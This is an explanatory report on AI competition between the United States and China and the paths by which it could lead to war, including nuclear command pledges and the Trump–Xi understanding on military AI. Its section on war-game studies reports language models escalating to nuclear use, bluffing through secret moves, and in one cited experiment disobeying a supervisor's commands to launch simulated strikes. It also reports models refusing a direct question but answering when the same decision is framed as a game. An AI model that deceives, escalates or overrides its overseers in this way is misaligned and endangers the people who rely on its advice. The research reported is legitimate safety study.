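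Judging by spending, companies seem to be pursuing superintelligence more than governments are. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach it by investing more than $53 billion, according to Roussel and colleagues. This is strong evidence that a Chinese company has that goal, but not that the Chinese government does. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million, which is tiny by comparison and looks more like a customer's budget than a state project to build superintelligence.

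American export controls are even harder to reconcile with the idea of an all-out race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment. Officials may want the revenue or hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but both are aims of ordinary commercial rivalry.

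AI companies have been inconsistent about slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI scaled back its development, but Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Later that month, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

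The evidence for a race to put existing AI into military use is much better. Hegseth openly announced one in his January memo, and Xi's calls for faster adoption suggest that China is competing too. An interviewee in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, so a three-month lead in model quality can quickly disappear. If that is right, the two armed forces could compete intensely without either government trying to build superintelligence.

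A government-run race to superintelligence would probably involve tight secrecy, strict controls on technology and state direction of the leading laboratories. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. But from outside, a well-hidden programme would look the same as no programme, and neither a Chinese analyst reading *Winning the Race* nor an American reading Alibaba's plan has a way to rule one out.

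## How the competition could lead to war

An arms race can go on for decades without a war, as the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union did. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND, contains conflicting views on whether a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would be more dangerous. According to Karl Mueller, such a race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and they then decided that an attack was worth the risk of retaliation.

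Researchers describe four main ways the competition could lead to war. Automated forces could start fighting before anyone can stop them. Two governments could each overestimate their own strength. One government could attack to stop another from pulling ahead. AI could also make a government fear that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Critics doubt at least one step in each scenario.

### Weapons that react to each other

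In May 2010, automated trading helped to drive US share prices down and back up again within about half an hour. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage fears that armed forces could stumble into a "flash war" in a similar way:

1. Each side lets machines detect threats and respond to them, because it expects the other side's machines to be faster.
2. A faulty sensor, a collision or a hacked signal looks like an attack.
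3. One side's machines fire, and the other side's machines fire back.
4. People die before either government understands what happened.
5. The two governments keep fighting instead of stopping.

Armed forces have already begun the first step by automating drones and air defences. Brundage adds that hotlines between leaders may be too slow for such a crisis. In 2025 he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for one.

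The last step, from accident to war, is the weakest, because Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If two patrols of armed drone boats sank each other in a disputed strait, both governments would lose some equipment, but there would be no war until someone ordered a second attack, and a telephone call might prevent that.

Brundage answers that leaders in past crises had at least a little time to work out what the other side intended, and that automated weapons could take that time away. The comparison with the 2010 flash crash is also limited, because stock exchanges could cancel some of the trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. If the machines sink a destroyer with 300 people on board, each government will know that it gave no order, but it can't be sure the same is true of the other. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much the machines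 can destroy before a person steps in, and is probably small if they shoot only at other machines.

### Asking a language model what to do

Leaders who are short of time might also ask an AI system for advice. Researchers have studied what that advice might be by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model ran ten times in each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 simulations. All five models escalated early on, and the countries kept building up their forces even when nobody had attacked them. In the peaceful starting situation, nuclear attacks made up about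 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them about 7% of the time and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are now out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer ones against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed power. Every turn, it announced an intended action and then secretly chose its real one, so it could bluff. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached at least the level in the heading.

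| Model | Using tactical nuclear weapons | Threatening strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how reckless GPT-5.2 was. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though its own choices had already been severe. Gemini itself chose all-out war in one game. No model picked any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

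Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single pieces of advice instead of having them play a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country had to decide, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2%. On average, they recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when North Korea had to decide and 10% when the United States did.

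GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never recommended them in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Some of this difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% per game (1 − 0.98^16). The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, since one side had to lose each of Payne's games. Neither experiment gives a good estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

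Language models give unstable advice about escalation, and a president who asked once, in one language, would not see the variation. When Jensen and colleagues asked a question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of an invented conflict and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

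*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that adding two simple, non-technical measures to a war game from an earlier study substantially reduced escalation, and concludes that it is premature to restrict the use of language models in national security. The result suggests that careful users can get less escalatory advice. But other small changes can presumably increase escalation, and officials in a crisis may not word their questions carefully. Explicit orders may not be enough to prevent escalation either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

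Researchers can use war games of this kind to find out whether a model gives inconsistent advice and which changes in the question affect it. They cannot use them to estimate how likely a war is, because that depends on whether leaders would follow the advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier war game about a US-China conflict included national-security experts, and the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts. Even so, a model may behave differently when it interprets a crisis as fictional. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

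### Two governments that both expect to win

Governments usually have good reason to settle a dispute peacefully, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail to reach a deal. One reason is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If both think state A has a 60% chance of winning, A will settle for any share above 0.5 and B for any share above 0.3, so both would prefer a split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If instead A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, A will hold out for at least 0.6 and B for at least 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory will satisfy both.

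AI could make such disagreements more common, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Inspectors once told the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart, though they looked the same from the outside, by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no comparable physical signature.

Officials may count advanced chips instead, but this can mislead them. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Ukraine uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest computers, with real effect on the battlefield. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither example requires a large data centre, so a government that judged a rival by its data centres would miss both.

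Secrecy makes the problem worse. A state that has found a way into its rival's military networks could make the rival more cautious by proving it, which might prevent a war. But the rival would then fix the vulnerability, so the state wants to keep its access secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

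This chain is most likely to break at the step from uncertainty to confidence, because uncertainty can just as easily make leaders cautious. In a 2025 chapter for RAND, Fearon suggests that governments worried about hidden intrusions will doubt whether any complex operation would work, which could be "a mild force for peace". In the example, if A put its chance of winning at 50% and B put its own at 30%, they would have more room for a deal than if they agreed on the odds. War becomes possible only if the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100% by more than the combined costs of fighting. Nuclear weapons can raise those costs so high that no amount of overconfidence could outweigh them. The risk is greater if both governments expect a war to stay limited, for example to the sea and air around Taiwan.

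Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, also sees ambiguity as the main danger, but she thinks a fast and visible move to AGI could be safer than a slow and murky one. She compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate. Once rivals had AGI, they could use it to simulate crises, and they might avoid some wars if their simulations predicted the same harmful consequences.

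Most of the benefit in this argument comes from governments being able to see what their rivals are doing. Kreps assumes that they can observe things like test results and the scale of each other's training runs, and she accepts that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may put itself at a disadvantage. A fast, secret race would combine the ambiguity that worries her with the haste that worries Brundage. Fearon's chapter also gives a reason to doubt the simulations. Great-power crises are rare and differ from one another, so leaders would have no good way to check whether AGI's forecasts were better than their own. If an American system and a Chinese one disagreed, each government would probably believe its own system.

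### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Two governments can agree completely about their relative strength and still go to war if they expect it to change. Fearon's 1995 article calls this a commitment problem, because the state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to behave well once it is the stronger of the two.

In a simple example of the problem, two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability p in the first period and p − Δ in the second. Fighting costs it c in either period. In each period, the rising state offers a share, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Both states know all these numbers, neither discounts the future, and only a war can prevent the shift in power.

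If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2p − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will offer only what its weakened rival could get by fighting, p − Δ − c. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + p − Δ − c. The declining state prefers war if

2p − c > 1 + p − Δ − c, which simplifies to Δ > 1 − p.

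If p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, war is worth 1.3 to the declining state. When Δ is 0.2, peace can be worth 1.4, so the two states can avoid a war. When Δ is 0.4, peace is worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks. The rising state would promise a better deal later to prevent this, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it.

The cost of war, c, does not appear in the final condition because the declining state loses c whether it fights or waits. If it waits, the rising state takes advantage of its reluctance to fight and offers it c less. This holds only while c is small, because the rising state can't offer less than nothing. If Δ is 0.4 and c is 0.5, the declining state will get nothing in the second period, so peace is worth 1 to it and war only 0.9. Between nuclear powers, c could be many times the value of anything they are fighting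 over.

Attacking also makes sense only if the declining state is fairly sure the shift will happen. If there is a 50% chance of a Δ of 0.4 and a 50% chance of no change, waiting is worth 1.4 on average, which is more than war is worth. The chance of the shift would have to exceed 75% to justify attacking.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would make Δ large. (He calls the resulting attack preemptive, but scholars usually call it preventive and reserve "preemptive" for striking first when an enemy is about to attack.) Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies will need several more years to absorb it. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design still requires funding, manufacturing and training. If Mueller and Fearon are right,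 power will shift in smaller steps, and governments will have a chance to bargain at each one.

Leaders would have to believe that an attack would stop their rival without bringing intolerable losses on their own country, and this is the weakest step in the argument that the competition could lead to war. A missile can destroy a data centre, but copies of the software may exist elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how to rebuild it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an apparently harmless activity, especially since many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. China may not want to attack anyway. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results and try to put them to use faster, in which case bombing the laboratories would make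 little sense.

Rendall and colleagues still see some risk. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for a war to start.

Smaller attacks seem more likely than an open war. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible methods, some of which would be cheap and hard to trace. A cheap attack can be tempting even if it will probably fail. The victim might then retaliate based on a guess about who was responsible. The two governments would face the same question as after the drone-boat incident, except that one of them would know the attack was deliberate.

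### The fear of losing the power to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on missiles that would survive a first strike, whether in submarines or on trucks that can move and hide. AI might help an enemy find both by combining data from satellites, sonar and other sensors. A government that feared this might put its missiles on higher alert or give more officers authority to launch them. In a crisis, each side could then fear that the other was about to strike, and one might fire first.

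Even with better detection, a strike would still be far from safe for a leader to order. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 50 launchers, and its chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 39% chance that at least one survives, perhaps with several warheads. The attacker also could not test its plan beforehand, so it would not know which row of the table applied. The calculation would understate the attacker's chances if a single breakthrough, such as disabling the enemy's command network, could stop all the launchers at once.

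Fearon argues that the defender would have many ways to respond, even against AI far more capable than people. The defender could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, bury spare warheads and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Submarines no longer safe in the ocean could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy. If a missile shield became nearly perfect, a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory.

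His argument also weakens the case for preventive war. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade. If a lead in AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival either, the rival has much less to fear from falling behind, and Δ is smaller than it seems.

Fearon argues convincingly that neither side is likely to get a safe first strike, but he acknowledges that the measures governments might take to make sure of that could create new dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could be stolen or discovered. Missiles that need no further contact after launch would be safe from hackers, but nobody could recall them. In a partial precedent, worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo.

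Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more risk in a crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side fears the other will shoot first. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries could make governments quick to fire.

### Automated launch and the "dead hand"

A government that fears an attack on its leaders could arrange for retaliation to go ahead without them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", which leaders could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. The crew could fire a rocket that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles as it flew over the country. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered removing the crew but decided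 to keep it.

Rendall and colleagues cite the dead hand as a precedent for automated launch, which they suggest might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to leave launch decisions to people.

An automated system can also make a threat more believable. The enemy knows that a leader who threatens nuclear retaliation may lose their nerve, whereas a machine would launch whenever fixed conditions were met. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in survey experiments. Payne reports they found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

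Surveys can show whether people believe such a threat, but a real government might respond by preparing to strike first. In Payne's simulations, high credibility on both sides sped up the conflict instead of deterring it. His players were language models, so this is weak evidence about human leaders, but it illustrates how an enemy can believe a threat and still refuse to give in.

People who worked on Perimeter have offered a different defence of it, that it gave leaders more time to decide. Leaders who knew that their country would retaliate even if they were dead could wait to see whether an attack was real instead of launching at the first warning. In a flash war, automation would have the opposite effect. The argument is strongest for a system like Perimeter, which waited for explosions and still had a crew. It doesn't apply to a machine that launches on a warning from satellites or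 radar.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few. He was right, but a machine programmed to retaliate after every warning would have launched. Even a very reliable machine becomes dangerous if a country relies on it for long enough. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching by mistake each year, the risk of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5%. If two rivals each had such a machine, the risk would be almost 10%, and the first mistaken launch would probably trigger the other machine.

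## What the United States, China and other nuclear powers have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed the principle that people should control nuclear weapons or decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

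| Government | Where and when | What people are to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| United States, Britain and France | Working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
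| United States and China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
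| Russia | National report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in nuclear matters |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions on nuclear use, through "meaningful human control" |

### What the nuclear pledges leave open

The word "informing" makes the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet missile warning of 1983 to be a false alarm, was informing a decision that Soviet leaders would make. If software had done his job and passed the warning upwards, those leaders would still have decided whether to launch. That arrangement would have satisfied the Biden–Xi statement but would probably have broken the 2022 promise, because judging whether a warning is real is critical to informing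 the decision.

Even the 2022 wording does not specify how much a person has to do. An officer who confirms whatever the software reports would still count as involved, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many officers would confirm it. A president could also make the final choice from a list of attack options that AI had helped to draw up.

These promises also would not clearly rule out a system like the Soviet "dead hand", because people would be involved in switching it on and in sending the launch orders.

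The promises are in working papers, strategies and national reports, which each government can change unilaterally. The United States has gone a little further by putting a version of its promise into law. The defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions, though this principle does not cover the steps that inform those decisions. The Trump administration, which inherited the American pledge, repeated it in May 2026, three months after declining to endorse the declaration on military AI at the A Coruña summit.

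Russia accepts the principle of human control but resists attempts to define it. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but objected to including "meaningful human control" or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements.

The nuclear powers have not agreed on what "human control" means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds little clarity about how states define that term or "human-in-the-loop". According to the Arms Control Association, no major nuclear powers are holding talks on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

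Other governments have tried to push the nuclear powers through the UN. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither rejects human control of nuclear weapons, so their opposition seems to reflect reluctance to let the Assembly set terms for their arsenals. The resolution is not binding, and it won far fewer votes than the 156 the committee gave its resolution on autonomous weapons that month. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva, but *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange.

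### The Biden–Xi statement and the talks around it

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, treats this as evidence of a growing consensus that AI should not replace human judgement in either authorising or executing a launch. The Lima statement is narrower because it does not mention execution. But a fact sheet attributes the same words to both governments, which is not true of any statement on military AI from their 2026 meetings.

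The leaders' statement came after a single round of official talks. According to Fudan University, Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and the two teams met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

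More than two years passed without another round of talks. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026) considers this significant given how fast AI had advanced in the meantime (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held the first meeting of their new dialogue just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and placed them within trade consultations. This is an odd setting for talks about weapons, because finance officials are not in charge of them.

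After the summit, the American and Chinese governments each published a list of results, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established a dialogue on risks and benefits, which the United States called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Both also announced a communication channel for incidents. The United States said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026," while China said "in November 2026."

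The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this, it said that China respected the American wording but did not say that China would adopt it, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). If the governments describe even the name of their dialogue differently, their accounts of what they agreed about weapons need careful comparison.

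The two presidents also stressed different things. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Hours before they met, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position as well. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese government's summary of the meeting, in which Trump appears much closer to Xi and says that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published its own summary by the following morning.

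The incident channel's purpose is still unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public information about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent has spoken of incidents involving each side's models, which might mean an AI agent breaking into a foreign network. A clash between drones might go through the military crisis communications that the governments separately agreed to speed up, or through both channels.

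### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives his words. He put the understanding in three ways:

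- People should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first of these versions covers every military decision, however small. The other two cover only major decisions, and the last applies only to the launch. A commander who ordered an offensive and left the rest to machines would comply with the last version but not the first.

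Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions none of them. In the English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains the same sentence and nothing on military decisions. It names four senior Chinese officials who attended, including the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the vice-premier He Lifeng, but nobody from the armed forces. It also reports that Trump proposed cooperation on super intelligence, alongside farm products and energy.

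Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent may have described a real understanding even though the Chinese readout does not mention it. Governments choose what to put in a readout, and this one says the leaders also discussed other international issues, which it does not name. His description also fits China's 2025 white paper. But Xi's sentence is about AI in general, and an American official who wanted good news from the trip could easily have interpreted it as a military commitment. Neither government appears to have published a text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither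 had explained how the understanding would work.

There is also no sign that the dialogue met in November. In a 10 November speech quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a session, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. The leaders agreed, however, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

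### Which systems, what is "major", who decides and who checks

The Shenzhen understanding and the Geneva text seem to cover different systems. Bessent's remarks concern "SI", so whether they apply to a weapon depends on whether it uses AI, whereas the expert group's definition in Geneva depends on what the weapon can do. An autonomous weapon with simple programming might fall under the Geneva text but not the Shenzhen understanding. The understanding seems to cover decision-support systems, which the Geneva text might not, because they use AI and shape military decisions. But an officer who approves a computer's target within 20 seconds is already "involved".

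Nobody has explained what counts as a "major" military action. A nuclear launch would count, an invasion presumably would, and sinking a destroyer with 300 people aboard probably would. An attack by 500 drones that each choose one vehicle to strike is much harder to classify, because the strikes are small individually but not in total. People could also disagree about whether a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity is a major military action or not a military action at all.

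The threshold matters most for the accidental "flash war" that Brundage fears. Such a war would begin with small exchanges, and each response might be too small to require human involvement. An understanding limited to major actions could therefore leave the early steps to machines and bring people in only once the fighting was serious.

Bessent did not say whether the human must be, for example, the president, a general or a drone operator, or whether involvement means giving the order, approving it or watching a screen. He also didn't say whether that person must be able to stop the operation. The drafts in Geneva did call for a responsible chain of command and a way to deactivate the weapon, though the adopted text requires deactivation only where feasible.

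Neither government has described any arrangement for checking compliance. Officials in Beijing could hardly tell whether an American commander had studied a plan or merely accepted it.

On a lenient reading, both countries could comply with the understanding without changing anything. China already accepts highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a person will presumably order any major operation as long as people run both armies. On the strictest reading, the United States would have to change a good deal, because a person would have to take part in each shot that Phalanx fires in automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as taking part.

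### The same week in Geneva

While Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States was in Geneva opposing a mandate for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary praised a limit on military AI as an achievement of the trip.

The two positions can be reconciled. American officials object to binding rules more than to the idea that people should decide, and an unwritten understanding with one rival is easy to abandon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The CCW also deals with specific kinds of weapons, so "major military operations" would fit awkwardly into one of its protocols.

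Even so, the contrast counts against a strong reading of the understanding. If both governments believed that people must take part in any military decision AI makes, they could have written some of this into the Geneva text on human control. Russia might well have blocked the result, but the United States and China would still have endorsed the same words in front of more than a hundred other governments.

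### What an unwritten understanding is worth

Such statements are open to criticism. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The competition has also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the value both sides place on AI in their rivalry makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together.

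A channel can still be useful because, as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns, a government could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, a prompt explanation from Washington would give Beijing a reason to wait. Without a channel, that explanation might go to an embassy official who has never heard of the test. Analysts told CBS News that the September steps mattered because working groups can similarly keep disputes from growing.

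But the recipient has to believe the message, and a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same one. Messages are more believable if the two sides have already used the channel for minor incidents that the other could check, which is a good reason to agree on low thresholds early. In a flash war, a channel first used during the crisis may also be too slow.

Public commitments can also help by setting expectations. If both leaders have publicly ruled out autonomous action in major operations, an officer who wants to automate one has to explain why the president's commitment does not apply, and a rival that finds out can cite a specific commitment when it complains. The Biden–Xi statement has this advantage because both governments stand behind its wording. The Shenzhen understanding barely has this advantage so far because China has not publicly repeated what Bessent described.

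An understanding could even be dangerous if people believe it but armed forces do not follow it. If Chinese drones sank an American warship without anyone ordering the attack, officials in Washington who doubted that China kept people in charge would at least consider a malfunction. If they trusted the promise made in Shenzhen, they would conclude that a Chinese commander had ordered the attack, and they would have more reason to retaliate. The promise therefore makes a crisis safer only if armed forces keep it, and nobody outside them can currently tell whether they do.

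Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Public descriptions of the action plan they commissioned in Shenzhen do not mention military AI, though the plan would be an obvious place to record the understanding in both languages.

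## Proposals to limit the competition and how they could be verified

The Shenzhen understanding gives neither government a way to check that the other is keeping it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are considering a stronger agreement not to train superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each gets 10 if both keep the agreement and 4 if they race openly, so both prefer the agreement. But if one of them trains superintelligence in secret and succeeds, it gets 30 and the other gets 0.

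If neither can check on the other, A does better by cheating when B complies (30 instead of 10) and by racing when B cheats (4 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so they end up with 4 each. The numbers are illustrative, but they help show what each proposal would change.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | Why a state might comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence-building measures | Governments that agree to them, often only two | Misunderstandings and dangerous encounters | Neither side wants an accidental war |
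| Visible restraint | The leading state alone | How it uses powerful AI | A frightened rival might attack it |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody formally | Projects that could give one state dominance | Rivals would wreck the project |
| Moratorium or ban | Member states and their companies | Large training runs, or superintelligence itself | It fears losing control of AI and can see that others comply |
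| International agency or joint project | Member states | Dangerous work outside the agency's supervision | It gets a share of the benefits and assurance about its rivals |

### Hotlines and incident rules

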